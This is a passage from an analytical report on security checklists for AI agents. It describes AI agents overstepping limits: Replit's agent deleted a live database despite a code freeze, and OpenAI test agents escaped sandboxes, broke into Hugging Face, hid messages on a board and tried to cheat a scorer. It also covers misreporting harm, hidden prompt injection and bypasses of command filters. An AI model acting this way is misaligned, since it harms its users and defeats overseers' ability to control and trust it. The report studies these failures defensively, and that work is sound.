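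NIST (2026) published an outline in January with worked entries for predictive AI, meaning systems that forecast things such as when a machine will need repair. Its summary table lists eleven safeguards. Five are in the moderate baseline, which NIST assumes the organisation has already implemented, and six come from elsewhere in the catalogue. The outline keeps the wording of all eleven requirements and adds guidance to each. It sets a value for only one, the timing of vulnerability scans, which should take place at deployment, after significant changes to the model or its data pipeline, and at intervals based on risk. That would cover a change of model, which OpenAI's list of reasons for a new review leaves out.

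These entries fit Pillitteri and Vassilev's expectation that safeguards for AI "will largely be similar to those required for any type of software". But they are weak evidence about agents, because predictive AI doesn't choose tools and the eleven entries are only illustrations. The method also starts from an existing catalogue, so it tends to turn up old safeguards that fit, although NIST invited proposals for new ones.

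There appears to be no public draft of the volume on agents. NIST planned an overview and four further volumes, the last of which, NISTIR 8605D, would cover single agents and groups of agents. It intended to release drafts of the overview and the predictive AI volume by June 2026 and finish the series in 2027, if it had the resources. The project page, updated on 20 October 2026, lists nothing newer than the January outline. The page is now titled *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems* because, under a September 2026 executive order, federal agencies must write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". NIST says use of the overlays will be voluntary. For now, a company that wants to apply the catalogue to an agent has to do the tailoring itself.

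### SQL injection and prompt injection

Most programs query databases in a language called SQL. Suppose vendors type their name into a box on a company's website to see their invoices, and a carelessly written program pastes whatever they type into the text of a query. If someone types a fragment of SQL instead of a name, the database may run it as a command and return every vendor's bank details. This attack is called SQL injection.

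The fix is a parameterised query. The program sends the database a command with a blank in it and supplies the name separately. The database parses the command before it reads the name, so it treats anything in the blank as a value to search for. If an attacker types a fragment of SQL, the database searches for a vendor with that name and finds none.

A language model has no such blank. It receives the developer's instructions and the invoice as one sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and repeatedly predicts the next one. A developer can label the invoice as data, but the label is just more text. David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, therefore argues in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* (December 2025) that prompt injection may never have a complete fix like the one for SQL injection. He published the piece because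 he had noticed that many security professionals assumed the two problems were alike.

David C accepts that some techniques make prompt injection harder, such as marking which text is data or training models to prioritise their developer's instructions. He is more sceptical of filters that block known phrases, because attackers can keep rewording their instructions, and he warns buyers about any product that claims to "stop" the attack. He prefers to treat the model as a confused deputy, a program that can be tricked into using its privileges for someone who has fewer. Developers can repair most confused deputies, but he considers a language model "inherently confusable". He advises designers to assume that an attacker might directly use every tool the agent can call, and to limit the damage with safeguards that don't rely on a model. If the remaining risk is too high, he suggests that the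 task may not suit a language model.

"All database queries use parameters" is close to an ideal checklist item, because a reviewer can check it in the code and a true "yes" removes the vulnerability. "The agent resists prompt injection" has neither advantage. A better item would require someone to accept the worst outcome that could follow if an attacker controlled the agent's tools, similar to OpenAI's "maximum completed effect".

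In its January outline, NIST advises developers to check incoming data for system commands "much in the way that SQL injection attacks are identified", a comparison that David C had warned against a month earlier. The advice is reasonable for predictive AI, since a system that forecasts repairs doesn't follow instructions in its data. But copying the sentence into the volume on agents would be a mistake, because the malicious text there may be an ordinary English request containing nothing that looks like a command.

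The main reply to David C's pessimism is that the separation can be built outside the model. He cites a 2025 design by Debenedetti and colleagues at Google and ETH Zurich, in which one model receives only the user's request and writes a short program for the task. Another model, which has no tools, reads the untrusted content and extracts values from it. Ordinary software then runs the program, records where each value came from, and applies fixed rules about which values each action can use. The invoice agent could have a rule that account numbers must come from the vendor database. Hidden text might still corrupt the account number that the second model extracts, but the software would block the payment.

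This is fairly close to a parameterised query, because the steps exist before any model reads the invoice. Both models are as confusable as before, so it doesn't refute David C, but it suggests that a narrow agent can have a structural fix for some attacks. But a false amount on an invoice is still a valid value, and someone has to write the rules. The design also works poorly when the untrusted content is supposed to determine the steps, as when a user asks an agent to deal with whatever is in the inbox.

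David C also likes a simpler rule from an online discussion between two developers: when a model processes information from someone, its privileges should drop to that person's. An invoice agent that followed this rule literally could never pay anyone, because a vendor has no right to move the company's money. The company would have to split the agent in two, as it would under Rittenhouse and Johnson's design rule.

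SQL injection persisted for years even though a structural fix existed. The attack is nearly 30 years old, and by David C's account it peaked around 2010, after many websites had come to depend on SQL without protecting themselves. A decade of breaches then led to better defaults, and the attack is now rare on websites. He fears that prompt injection will rise in the same way but be less likely to decline afterward. The delay also suggests that many companies may still not meet a checklist requirement even when it is familiar.

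### Two penetration tests of agent products

*Lessons from Penetration Tests on Large-Scale Agent Systems* (Eykholt, Kirat and colleagues, 2026) describes attacks by an IBM Research team on two unnamed proprietary agent products in 2025. The team wanted to know whether products that go through stricter coding standards and reviews have the same problems as open-source agents, and it found many familiar weaknesses.

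The first product was an assistant that fixes bugs in software on GitHub. When a developer tags a bug report, the assistant reads it, finds the relevant code and proposes a fix. It can then write the change for the developer to approve. The testers had access to the assistant's code and worked on a copy isolated from customers. They considered an attacker who could only write bug reports and comments.

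Such an attacker could hide instructions in a report so that the developer saw blank space while the assistant read the full text. When a report contradicted the code, the assistant often relied on the report, so a false bug description could affect the assistant's proposed fix. The assistant also gave detailed feedback when an attack failed. Since anyone could install it, an attacker could practise on a private project before attacking a valuable one.

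The assistant could run only approved commands on its host computer, and its developers had drawn up the list from commands it often used in benchmark tests. Some of those commands have little-known features that run other commands, and the filter did not block them. The testers used these features to run their own code and connect to an outside server. They then found that the assistant's environment was not properly isolated and could reach stored copies of other customers' projects.

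The second product was a platform on which users build their own chatbot agents. Users could add tools written in Python, and the platform ran the code with very few restrictions. In one test, the model identified a piece of code as possibly unsafe and ran it anyway. The testers didn't need the model, because a debugging page let them run their code directly. They found no limits on outbound traffic, security certificates left in the environment, and files that persisted between sessions, which might let one user see another's data.

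Nearly all the weaknesses in the second product could have existed in a web service without any AI. The first product had both AI-specific and ordinary weaknesses. The attacker got in through prompt injection but reached other customers' projects because of a weak command filter and poor isolation. A properly configured sandbox would have protected those projects, and limits on outbound traffic would have blocked the connection to the outside server. Neither would have prevented the assistant from proposing a bad repair in the project it was supposed to work on.

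Afterwards the testers asked both teams which safeguards they had relied on. The first team treated the developer's tag as consent to everything the assistant did. This was weak human approval, because the developer couldn't see the hidden instructions and hadn't seen any of the proposed actions. The team had also used the command filter and trusted its company's existing cloud infrastructure, which had monitoring. The monitoring raised no alarm because the malicious activity came from a trusted internal service, not an outside address. A team in this position could probably have truthfully answered "yes" to checklist items on approval, restricted tools and monitoring.

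Eykholt and colleagues cover only two products and do not say how many attempts failed. Their findings are demonstrations that involved no victims. They show that stricter development processes did not keep basic weaknesses out of these products, but they do not show how common such weaknesses are.

The team also reviewed the February 2026 code of OpenClaw, an open-source personal assistant. It had many more defences than the two products, including lists of approved users and tools and sandboxes for several functions, but its rules had become so complicated that users could easily misconfigure them. OpenClaw's main session also ran outside a sandbox by default, with the same privileges as the user, so a hidden instruction could in theory lead the agent to edit its own settings and switch off its security features. Eykholt and colleagues consider this a consequence of letting an agent act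 as the user rather than an ordinary bug that a patch would fix. A sandbox would still help, but it would also make the assistant less useful.

### Whether good security hygiene is enough

Many practitioners think that familiar security measures will provide most of the protection agents need. IT Brew's *7 tried-and-true controls for agentic AI* collects their advice, which includes logs, least privilege, sandboxes and a named person to call when an agent breaks. Meghan Hollis, an analyst at the research firm Gartner, says that companies can build a sandbox from ordinary network separation and firewall rules, and that "we've been doing this for decades". The list also includes a less proven measure, a "guardian agent" that uses AI to watch other agents.

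The penetration tests partly support the practitioners. In both products, one user's agent could reach other people's data through weaknesses that a competent security team would recognise. Fixing those first is sensible, because the fixes are known and protect against attacks that nobody has thought of yet. But the first team already had a command filter and monitoring. Its monitoring had worked for conventional applications but needed a different target for an agent that attackers can control from inside. "Good hygiene" has to include this adjustment, which takes knowledge that many developers lack. Eykholt and colleagues therefore want researchers to supply ready-made, hardened sandboxes that non-expert developers can add.

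NIST's August 2025 concept paper, which Cybersecurity Dive quotes, describes AI systems as "predominantly software" that nonetheless bring different security challenges. In October 2026, NIST and two other US agencies published guidance on one such challenge, incidents in which the agent is the source and not the target. National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* (2026) explains that the guidance covers significant actions that neither the operator nor an attacker instructed, if they breach the limits of the task or the measures for human oversight. The examples include unauthorised financial transactions. The renewal of the subscription would probably qualify if the company regarded the new contract as significant.

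The guidance is mainly for organisations that train or evaluate agents, and many of its recommended measures are old, including least privilege, approved network destinations and drills. The newer assumption behind them is that operators should expect agents to find and exploit misconfigurations frequently, even with no attacker involved. Response plans may need more revision than the preventive measures. A NIST report on a workshop with more than 400 participants warns that response procedures made for conventional software "may fracture or be incomplete", according to MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map*.

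How much harm ordinary security measures can prevent depends mostly on what an agent is allowed to do. If an agent only reads invoices and drafts a summary for an accountant, isolation and narrow access could prevent most serious harm, even if hidden text fooled the model completely. An agent that pays invoices can do harm with the access it legitimately has, so it also needs rules about which commitments it can make and where payment details must come from. Finance departments offer more models for such rules than software security does, because they have long set signing limits for employees and required a second person to confirm a change of bank account.

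## Whether the items match the causes of real incidents

Estimating a checklist's coverage requires collecting incidents, deciding what caused each one, and deciding which items would have dealt with that cause. The last two steps depend on judgement, so two careful people could get quite different figures from the same incidents.

### A catalogue of agent failures

Wang and colleagues at Texas A&M University compiled a catalogue of agent failures, mostly with language models, as the basis for ROGUE-AI, a system that rebuilds reported incidents to test their causes. The catalogue is useful here because it separates real harm from demonstrations. The models found 253 cases in six rounds of web searches, all first reported between January 2025 and October 2026. A model then checked each case against the most detailed source it could open, such as the company's account or a researcher's disclosure.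 It confirmed 168 cases as recorded and another 76 after a correction, usually to a number, a date or the name of a model. Seven cases remained unconfirmed, and two conflicted with their sources. One of the two was a news story that an AI agent had deleted a finished season of a Swedish television show; the broadcaster's investigation attributed the deletion to human error.

Of the 244 verified cases, 199 were eligible for the rest of the study. In these cases, an action that the agent chose caused the harm, and researchers could reproduce the case without training a model. Wang and colleagues excluded agents that did what a malicious owner wanted, as well as failures of the vendor's own infrastructure. Excluding infrastructure failures makes sense in a study of agents' decisions, but it leaves out some incidents that a checklist could prevent. For example, IBM's testers found a debugging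 page on an agent platform that let them run their own code. If a criminal had used that page to steal data, the theft would probably not have been eligible.

Two models from different vendors labelled each case, including what caused the harm and whether there was an attacker. They disagreed on at least one label in 134 cases, and a third model settled those disagreements. One author read 30 random cases and agreed with the final labels for attacker and cause in all of them. The third model also relabelled the 72 cases of real harm without being shown the existing labels. Its labels matched the existing ones for attacker in 66 cases, but for cause in only 55. The number of cases with an attacker is therefore fairly reliable, but the count for any particular cause could be off by several cases.

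When a report named several causes, the models labeled the incident with the one closest to the agent's decision. Suppose someone gives an agent a vague task and the password to the live database, and the agent deletes the wrong data. The label is "wrong target", although the company might reasonably blame whoever shared the password. Checklist items mostly cover what people set up beforehand, so someone still has to work out from each label what a person could have done differently.

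### Harm without an attacker

Of the 199 cases, 72 did harm in real use, 89 are attacks that researchers demonstrated on shipped products, 28 come from vendors' own evaluations, and 10 are attack campaigns described in threat reports.

The demonstrations and the cases of real harm had very different causes. Of the 89 demonstrations, 88 involved an attacker and 76 were prompt injection. Of the 72 cases of real harm, 62 had no attacker and only 2 were prompt injection. The share of real harm without an attacker would stay above three quarters under either of two changes to the labels: deciding all six disagreements about the attacker the other way (56 of 72), or counting the ten attack campaigns as real harm (62 of 82).

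The table lists the causes of the 72 incidents. The last column compares them with the twelve requirements described earlier. Wang and colleagues did not make this comparison.

| What the agent did | Cases of real harm | Closest requirements |
|---|---|---|
| Acted on the wrong database, file, recipient or amount | 23 | Least privilege; separate credentials |
| Took a serious step that a person would normally have to confirm | 21 | Human approval; least privilege |
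| Left the scope of its task to reach its goal | 10 | Sandbox and outbound limits |
| Broke an explicit rule from its user or owner | 7 | Human approval; least privilege |
| Followed a prompt injection | 2 | Untrusted content |
| Anything else | 9 | Varies |

On a generous reading, one or more of the twelve requirements are relevant to at least 63 of the 72 cases (88%). Most of these matches involve least privilege or human approval. Wang and colleagues recommend much the same measures, advising companies to prevent agents from accessing production credentials and to require a person's approval for payments and destructive commands.

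A relevant requirement can still be the wrong one for a particular agent. One agent with a cryptocurrency wallet sent a stranger about $441,000 worth of tokens because it got the unit wrong. Least privilege in its usual form wouldn't have helped, because sending tokens was the agent's job, but a cap on each transfer would have. In another case, the personal assistant OpenClaw had instructions only to suggest which emails to delete. It lost the instruction when it shortened its record of the conversation to save space, and then deleted more than 200 emails. "The agent asks before deleting" would have been a true checklist answer at launch, but only while the instruction stayed in the agent's context. A permission setting in the mail server would not have been lost when the agent shortened the conversation record.

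The 62 cases without an attacker are a problem for lists organised around attackers, such as OWASP's agentic Top 10, in which seven of the ten risks start with an attacker. Its safeguards are more widely useful than its risks suggest. A strict limit on what a tool can do works equally well whether a criminal or a misunderstanding prompted the call. But a filter for hidden instructions would not have helped in these 62 cases, because they contained no malicious instruction to find.

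The larger danger is probably how companies use such a list. A team might test its invoice agent on fifty doctored invoices, see it resist them all, and mark every risk as addressed. If the agent's test environment shares a payment account with the live system, those tests would not reveal it, and the next routine test could pay real money to fifty vendors. The adversarial tests, like the threat model, therefore need to include ordinary mistakes.

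Cases without an attacker also account for most of the recent growth in the catalogue. They rose from 13 in 2025 to 77 in the first ten months of 2026, while cases with an attacker rose from 50 to 59. Part of the rise may come from AI companies disclosing what went wrong in their own evaluations, where 30 of the 199 cases occurred, and part may reflect wider use of agents.

### What the public record leaves out

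Wang and colleagues counted only public reports, and they acknowledge that this favours incidents people write about. A company that loses its database notices the same day, and its staff may well post about it. If hidden text in an invoice leads an agent to send a vendor list to a stranger, the company may never find out. The counts are consistent with this bias. Data loss was the most common harm in real incidents, with 32 cases, while only 10 cases involved disclosure of data. Among the demonstrated prompt injections, 44 of 76 disclosed data. Either such attacks are rare in practice or they go unreported.

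A company that investigates itself and publishes the results will also look worse in these counts than one that does neither. Anthropic's products or evaluations appear in 53 of the 199 cases and OpenAI's in 50, far more than any other company's. Wang and colleagues attribute this to the size and openness of each user base and note that both totals include the companies' own evaluations.

In the Agent Incident Registry, which Wang and colleagues consider the closest catalogue to their own, 92 of 487 labelled records (19%) are safety failures without an adversary. The comparable figure for Wang and colleagues' 199 cases, including demonstrations, is 45%. The two projects use different categories and inclusion rules, so neither figure reliably estimates how often agents cause harm without an adversary. The number of agents running is also unknown, so these counts can't be used to calculate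 incident rates.

Past incidents are also a flawed measure of coverage because a catalogue contains incidents that happened despite existing safeguards, whereas the formula for prevented incidents starts from those that would happen without any. If many companies already defend themselves well against prompt injection, it will seldom appear in the catalogue, and the checklist item for those defences will look useless even if they prevent many incidents.

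We can therefore safely conclude that agents often do serious damage without an attacker and that a checklist has to address this. Only two of the 72 cases needed the item on untrusted content, but dropping it for that reason would be unsafe.

### How OWASP used incident data

OWASP used incident data when it revised its Top 10 for language-model applications, a separate list from the agentic Top 10. OWASP (2026) describes the research for the new edition, published in August, as grounded in thousands of real AI security incidents. Steve Wilson, who founded the list, says in OWASP's press release that the project tested its experts' judgement against those incidents and used the evidence "to sharpen how we prioritize risk". The release doesn't specify how much weight the incident data had in the ranking.

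Prompt injection still ranks first on OWASP's list, which must reflect experts' judgement. Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* quotes OWASP as saying that prompt injection would have missed the top ten if the ranking had used incident counts alone. OWASP says the count understates the risk because "teams fight injection hard", so few successful attacks reach a public database.

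That may be right, but a low count for any risk could be explained away by saying that the defences are working. The explanation would be more convincing if companies with weak defences suffered many more injections than companies with strong ones. Severity is a better argument for keeping prompt injection near the top, because counting cases gives a deleted inbox the same weight as a breached company. An attacker chooses the most damaging thing an agent can do, whereas a mistake is as likely to be trivial as serious.

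The incident data seem to have had more influence lower down the list. Excessive agency, giving a model more functions, permissions or autonomy than it needs, rose from sixth to third. Michael Bargury of Zenity, a security company that backs the project, says in the release that this is where expert judgement and the incident record agree most clearly. Excessive agency also overlaps heavily with the two largest groups in Wang and colleagues' catalogue. Misinformation ranks only seventh, although Infosecurity Magazine reports that OWASP counts it among the most common risks by number of incidents.

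### Replit's deletion of a production database

In July 2025, Replit's coding agent ran commands that deleted SaaStr's production database, the one behind the live site, and then misreported what it had done. SaaStr was in a code freeze, a period when nobody is supposed to change the software, and the user had told the agent many times to make no changes without permission. Replit's chief executive confirmed the deletion.

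Wang and colleagues trace the deletion to the use of one database for both the agent's development work and the live site. The agent's task seemed to require a database change, its credentials allowed one, and the only safeguard was a written instruction. The case would fit two rows of the table, since the agent broke an explicit rule and acted on the wrong database.

Under either label, the relevant requirement is least privilege, which was missing here. An agent repairing a development copy does not need to delete live data. With separate databases and credentials, the same commands would have destroyed only the copy. Enforced approval would also have helped, if the database had refused the command until a person confirmed it. The user had asked for approval only in words, which the agent could ignore.

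None of the agent checklists compared earlier existed in July 2025. But least privilege had been standard advice for fifty years, and a reviewer did not need to understand language models to ask whether the agent could delete live data. Replit was probably better placed than its customer to act on the answer.

### EchoLeak in Microsoft 365 Copilot

EchoLeak, reported in 2025, was a weakness in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that works with a company's emails and documents. Researchers showed that text planted by an outsider could get the assistant to send private data to an outside address without the user clicking anything. Although this was a demonstration and not an incident, it helps in judging a checklist's coverage because it shows which items a real attack of this kind would test.

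Two requirements apply to the Copilot case, one on untrusted content and one on outbound traffic. As David C argues, there is no complete safeguard against untrusted content. Outbound traffic can be limited, but the researchers could still get data out, so any limits Copilot had did not cover the route they used.

In four of the attacks that Wang and colleagues rebuilt, the product displayed an image in the agent's reply, and displaying the image was enough to send data to the attacker. The person completing a checklist may not recognize this as outbound traffic. A team could truthfully answer that its agent has no tool for contacting outsiders and still have this weakness. A better item would be "The agent cannot send data outside, including through anything the interface displays", but most people would think of adding the second half only after seeing such an attack.

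Most customers also couldn't have fixed the weakness, because Microsoft controls how Copilot displays its replies. Customers could have limited Copilot's access to data, which would have reduced the loss but left the weakness in place.

### The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke out of their isolated environments and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The test, ExploitGym, measures how well agents can attack software. OpenAI gives its own account in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, investigated separately with Redwood Research. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) write in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that they worked at OpenAI's offices for a total of six days. OpenAI could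 redact their report, but they state that it removed nothing important to their conclusions except where noted.

The first signs appeared during training runs in May, well before the break-in. Agents that were supposed to work separately began leaving messages for one another in a shared internal service, and some reached the internet. An OpenAI team noticed both in late May. By early July the agents' activity had caused an outage, and the security team opened an investigation, removed exposed credentials and rebuilt the service. The people leading that response did not know about the agents' messages or understand their significance, and the evaluations resumed.

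By 8 July the agents had a new message board. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 1,200 agents used it between 7 and 13 July. About 700 joined the attack, according to Wang and colleagues. The agents ran code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers and obtained some private data. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July. An alert at OpenAI led to an investigation on 19 July, and OpenAI connected the alert to the attack the next day.

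No person directed any of this. Many agents had tasks they could not solve, and they looked for ways to cheat instead of giving up. OpenAI found that none of its models had ever answered 198 of the test's 898 tasks correctly, and those 198 made up 93% of the tasks discussed on the message board. Greenblatt writes that within four hours the agents found a cheat that worked across the whole test, then spent days trying to get the scorer to accept it. The effort was pointless because OpenAI's version of the scorer never ran the check they were trying to get past.

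Several checklist items are relevant, and they failed in different ways. The agents escaped their sandbox. OpenAI says it had tested and validated the sandbox, and that the agents got out through previously unknown flaws. A reviewer who asked whether the agents ran in a tested sandbox would have been correctly told that they did.

OpenAI did not monitor these evaluations, although it already had a system that reads models' reasoning for signs of misbehaviour and ran it on many training runs and most internal use of coding agents. OpenAI now says the current version of this system would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents reached Hugging Face. That claim is somewhat generous, because the current version may include changes that OpenAI says it made after the incident to help its monitors spot this kind of behaviour.

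OpenAI had also left out the instructions, harness and automatic reviewers that protect its customers. In a test it built afterwards, agents given ChatGPT's instructions and harness were over 100 times less likely to compromise infrastructure. This is consistent with OpenAI's guide for companies, which calls instructions alone a weak defence, because a measure can make bad behaviour much rarer without reliably preventing it. Even rare behaviour will turn up when tens of thousands of agents are running.

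OpenAI had a response plan, but it did not work well enough. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed or failed to act on several signs that its models were breaking out of their test environments. OpenAI has since written clearer rules on when to escalate a concern, who can stop a run and who can approve restarting it. The rule on restarting seems the most valuable, because the evaluations resumed days before the break-in.

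The twelve requirements omit at least one cause of incidents. None of them covers whether the agent's task is possible, or what the agent should do if it isn't. Raftari (2026) compares three companies' incidents in *From Reactive Containment to Proactive Assurance* and argues that an agent facing an impossible task needs an authorised way to end it, such as reporting that it is blocked or asking for help. This also applies outside laboratories, where an invoice agent that has to clear every invoice by Friday, including one with no purchase order, is under some of the same pressure to find a workaround.

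A deployment checklist also might not have been used before this incident, because OpenAI was testing these agents, not launching them, and the environment was supposed to give them no access to real systems. OpenAI applied fewer safeguards in the test because it wanted to learn what the models could do. A checklist for agents that are about to gain access doesn't cover agents that aren't supposed to have any. Hugging Face couldn't have prevented the break-in by completing a checklist for its own agents either, because the agents that broke in belonged to someone else.

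### Anthropic's misconfigured evaluations

On 30 July 2026 Anthropic disclosed that its models had reached the systems of three real organisations during cybersecurity evaluations. Raftari reconstructs the events from Anthropic's later account and from Reuters. Anthropic had switched off the models' usual cyber safeguards for the tests. The instructions described an offline simulation, but an outside company's test environment was misconfigured and connected to the internet. The models attacked real systems as though they were part of the exercise. In one case the fictional target had the same name as a real organisation. In another, a model published a malicious package to the Python Package Index, a public library from which programmers install code.

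In this case, the people running the tests thought the agents were isolated, but the isolation was missing, so the agents did not have to defeat it. The relevant checklist item is the limit on outbound traffic, which a tester can check by trying to contact an outside address from inside the environment. Anthropic has since added validation before each evaluation, explicit instructions about scope, checks that tasks are solvable, and continuous monitoring of network activity.

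Google had a similar failure. According to Raftari, its Gemini model accessed three real organisations in May 2026 while the security company Irregular was evaluating it in an environment that also had an unintended internet connection. Google says the model stopped in all three cases, but it had already gained access. The public evidence on Google consists of press reports and company statements, so the cause is less certain than in Anthropic's case. If the accounts are accurate, both companies lacked a basic safeguard they believed they had.

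Anthropic's first review covered 141,006 evaluation sessions and missed an incident from January. The company found the incident only when it examined sessions the review had left out, and disclosed it in September. This is a problem for any estimate of checklist coverage, because even a company carefully searching its own records can overlook an incident.

Raftari concludes that a company has to verify an agent's limits while the agent is running rather than assume them. A check before launch would probably have caught Anthropic's misconfiguration if it was there from the start, but not a connection that someone opened later.

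### Whether hindsight always finds a matching item

A sceptic could object that it is too easy to match checklist items to the causes of incidents. The six agencies' guidance alone contains 140 items, and some of them are very broad. Least privilege, for example, appears to cover every incident, because any agent that did harm must have had the access to do it. By that standard coverage is close to 100%, and a company can't use the figure to judge its chances of avoiding the next incident.

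The objection is valid for the 88% figure, where an incident counted as covered if a requirement was merely relevant to it. A stricter rule is that the item must have been specific enough for a reviewer who knew the system, but not the coming incident, to answer "no". Fixing the problem behind that answer must also have been enough to block the harm or make it much less likely.

A checklist item matches the cause in Replit's case if it reads "the agent cannot delete live data". The answer would have been "no", and the remedy was obvious. If the item reads "the agent follows least privilege", a reviewer might have pointed to the code freeze and answered "yes". An item also matches the cause in Anthropic's case if it requires an attempted connection rather than just a statement that the environment is offline.

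EchoLeak mostly fails the stricter test. Under Rittenhouse and Johnson's design rule, no agent should combine sensitive data, untrusted content and a way to communicate externally. An assistant like Copilot breaks this rule, but so does nearly every assistant that reads a company's mail. A company following the rule would have had to give up much of what it bought the product for.

In OpenAI's case, an item asking whether the agents were sandboxed would not have caught the problem, because the accurate answer was "yes" and the agents got out anyway. An item asking whether the monitoring used elsewhere also ran on these evaluations would have received a "no", and OpenAI already had the means to fix that. It is less clear whether anyone would have thought to ask. OpenAI says that, "with the benefit of hindsight", some early signals should have triggered a faster response. The late-May observations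 look decisive now, but staff saw them among a great many other signals, most of which presumably led nowhere.

Four well-known cases can't show what percentage of incidents a checklist would cover, and people chose them partly because they are instructive. To measure coverage without hindsight, researchers could fix a checklist's wording and give reviewers pre-launch descriptions of many agents, some of which later caused incidents. The reviewers would complete the checklist without knowing which agents those were. The test needs agents that didn't cause incidents because an item that every agent fails would "cover" every incident without helping a company tell which launches are riskier.

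## Whether a safeguard stops the harm: incidents rebuilt with and without it

A checklist item can address the cause of an incident and still fail to prevent the incident, because the safeguard it calls for may not work. Testing a safeguard requires running an agent on the same task without the hazard, with the hazard, and with both the hazard and the safeguard. Wang and colleagues did this for 96 of the incidents in their catalogue, using 108 test versions. Their results are the most direct causal evidence so far about safeguards for agents.

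### The Replit deletion, rebuilt

In the rebuild of the Replit deletion, an agent works offline in a copy of a software project. A user reports that the feature for searching executives is broken, and the system prompt declares a code freeze. The project's documentation states that the test and live versions share one database. The test setup recreates the table of executives in that database, so an agent that runs the tests to check its fix deletes 1,206 live records.

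The comparison condition has the same task, tools and prompt, but its tests use a temporary database. After each session (one attempt by one agent), a program checks whether the live records are still in the database. The agent's own account doesn't count because it can be unreliable. In 77 of 136 harmful sessions, the final message from Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash omitted or denied the harm.

The effect of the hazard on a given model is the difference between two harm rates:

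effect = P(harm, hazard present) − P(harm, hazard removed)

If an agent wiped the records in 6 of 10 sessions with the shared database and in none with the temporary one, the effect would be 60 percentage points. This estimate is fair only if an agent can do the harm when the hazard is present but not when it is removed, and the two environments are otherwise identical. Wang and colleagues partly check this by running a deliberately reckless script in both environments.

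For the estimate to apply to the original incident, the agent must also come across the hazard while doing the task normally, without being steered toward it. Every detail of the reconstruction must come from the incident report or be a neutral default. Adding a deadline that the report doesn't mention, for example, would test a different claim.

Language models did most of the building and reviewing, and they made mistakes. When another model rebuilt 11 incidents without seeing the original versions, only 6 had the same outcome in both versions, with the incident either recurring or not. The overall harm rates were nearly the same, at 11 of 30 sessions in one set and 11 of 33 in the other, so the totals are more trustworthy than the result for any one incident.

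In the Replit rebuild, the five tested models wiped the live records in about half of their sessions overall, and in none of the 15 comparison sessions. But that average combines very different results. OpenAI's GPT-5.6-luna never wiped the records in 66 sessions, and two other models stopped to ask for permission when they ran inside the commercial coding products Codex CLI and Claude Code.

### How often the harm came back

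The five models came from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and DeepSeek, and each normally ran three times in every condition. Depending on the model, they did harm in 18% to 33% of sessions with the hazard and in at most 1% of comparison sessions without it. GPT-5.6-luna did harm in 64 of 357 sessions with the hazard and 1 of 549 without it. The rates with the hazard don't estimate how likely a deployed agent is to do harm, because every one of those sessions put a known hazard in the agent's way.

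Wang and colleagues report reproducing the harm in 89% of the rebuilds. That figure includes runs with older and weaker models, and rebuilds they changed after the first attempt produced no harm. In the main runs, at least one of the five models caused harm in 57 of the 108 rebuilds (53%).

Three sessions per condition is very few, so the team repeated 15 of the rebuilds 30 times with GPT-5.6-luna. Every rebuild that had produced harm did so again, and the others still produced none. The comparison conditions produced no harm in 600 sessions. Some harm rates changed, including one that fell from 3 of 3 sessions to 20 of 30.

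Differences between the rebuilds explain 75% of the variation in harm rates, and differences between the five models explain only 2%. This is encouraging for checklists, because most of their items concern the agent's environment, which the company can change. But the 2% would probably be higher with a wider range of models. Older and weaker models did harm in 23 rebuilds where none of the five did. On 63 of the rebuilds, a newer model, Claude Sonnet 5.5, did harm in 12% of sessions, compared with 15% to 35% for the five.

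All five models caused less harm in rebuilt prompt-injection incidents than in rebuilt incidents without an attacker. Claude Sonnet 4.6 caused no harm in 138 sessions with injected or other untrusted instructions, but caused harm in 26% of sessions without an attacker. Twelve rebuilt attacks on commercial products, including EchoLeak, succeeded in 2 of 180 sessions. This may be partly because the attacks were already public and nobody had reworked them for these models.

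Malicious add-ons caused harm far more often, in 49% to 73% of sessions. The user asks the agent to install an add-on, and the agent follows the add-on's setup steps as the attacker intended. Learning to ignore strange instructions in emails gives a model little protection here, so the checklist item on vetting tools still matters.

### Harm with a safeguard in place

Wang and colleagues ran 62 of the rebuilt incidents with safeguards taken from the incident's report or the vendor's later fix. For 25 of these, they also wrote an adaptive variant, where the same harm could occur in a form the safeguard might miss. The table totals the sessions across all five models.

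| Safeguard | Harm with the safeguard | Harm in the adaptive variants |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions or labels for the model | 26 of 198 (13%) | 6 of 15 (40%) |
| Checks on tool calls | 26 of 730 (4%) | 98 of 352 (28%) |
| Confirmation by a simulated user | 0 of 135 | Not tested |
| Tracking where data came from | 0 of 141 | 3 of 62 (5%) |

The rows cover different incidents, so comparing them doesn't rank the safeguards fairly. At least 5 of the 62 rebuilds produced no harm even without a safeguard, so any safeguard tested on them would seem to work. A safeguard with no recorded harm could also still fail. For a single model, no harm in 27 sessions is consistent with a true harm rate of up to about 12%.

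### Written instructions

The row for instructions covers rules in the system prompt, labels that mark text as untrusted, and a second model that monitors actions. Results depended heavily on the model. With these safeguards, GPT-5.6-luna did harm in none of 39 sessions, and Gemini 3.5 Flash did harm in 11 of 39.

*SEAM* (2026) reports a pre-registered test of a one-sentence instruction telling agents that operate a computer through its screen to check for dangers that become clear only from facts on several screens. The instruction lowered harmful actions by about 22 percentage points. The model tested, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, still took the harmful action in 55.5% of cases without extended reasoning and in 28.3% with it. The instruction also lowered scores on harmless tasks by 2.7 to 5.4 points.

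Wang and colleagues tested a written rule by rebuilding the start of the Hugging Face incident. They put 70 agents in separate containers and gave half of them a task they couldn't finish because another agent had the decryption key. A line in the configuration mentioned a shared message board, which nobody had told the agents to use. All 35 agents without a key read the board, and 11 posted requests for the key, the first after 62 seconds. When the same line mentioned a read-only service instead, none of the 70 agents posted, although the board was still running.

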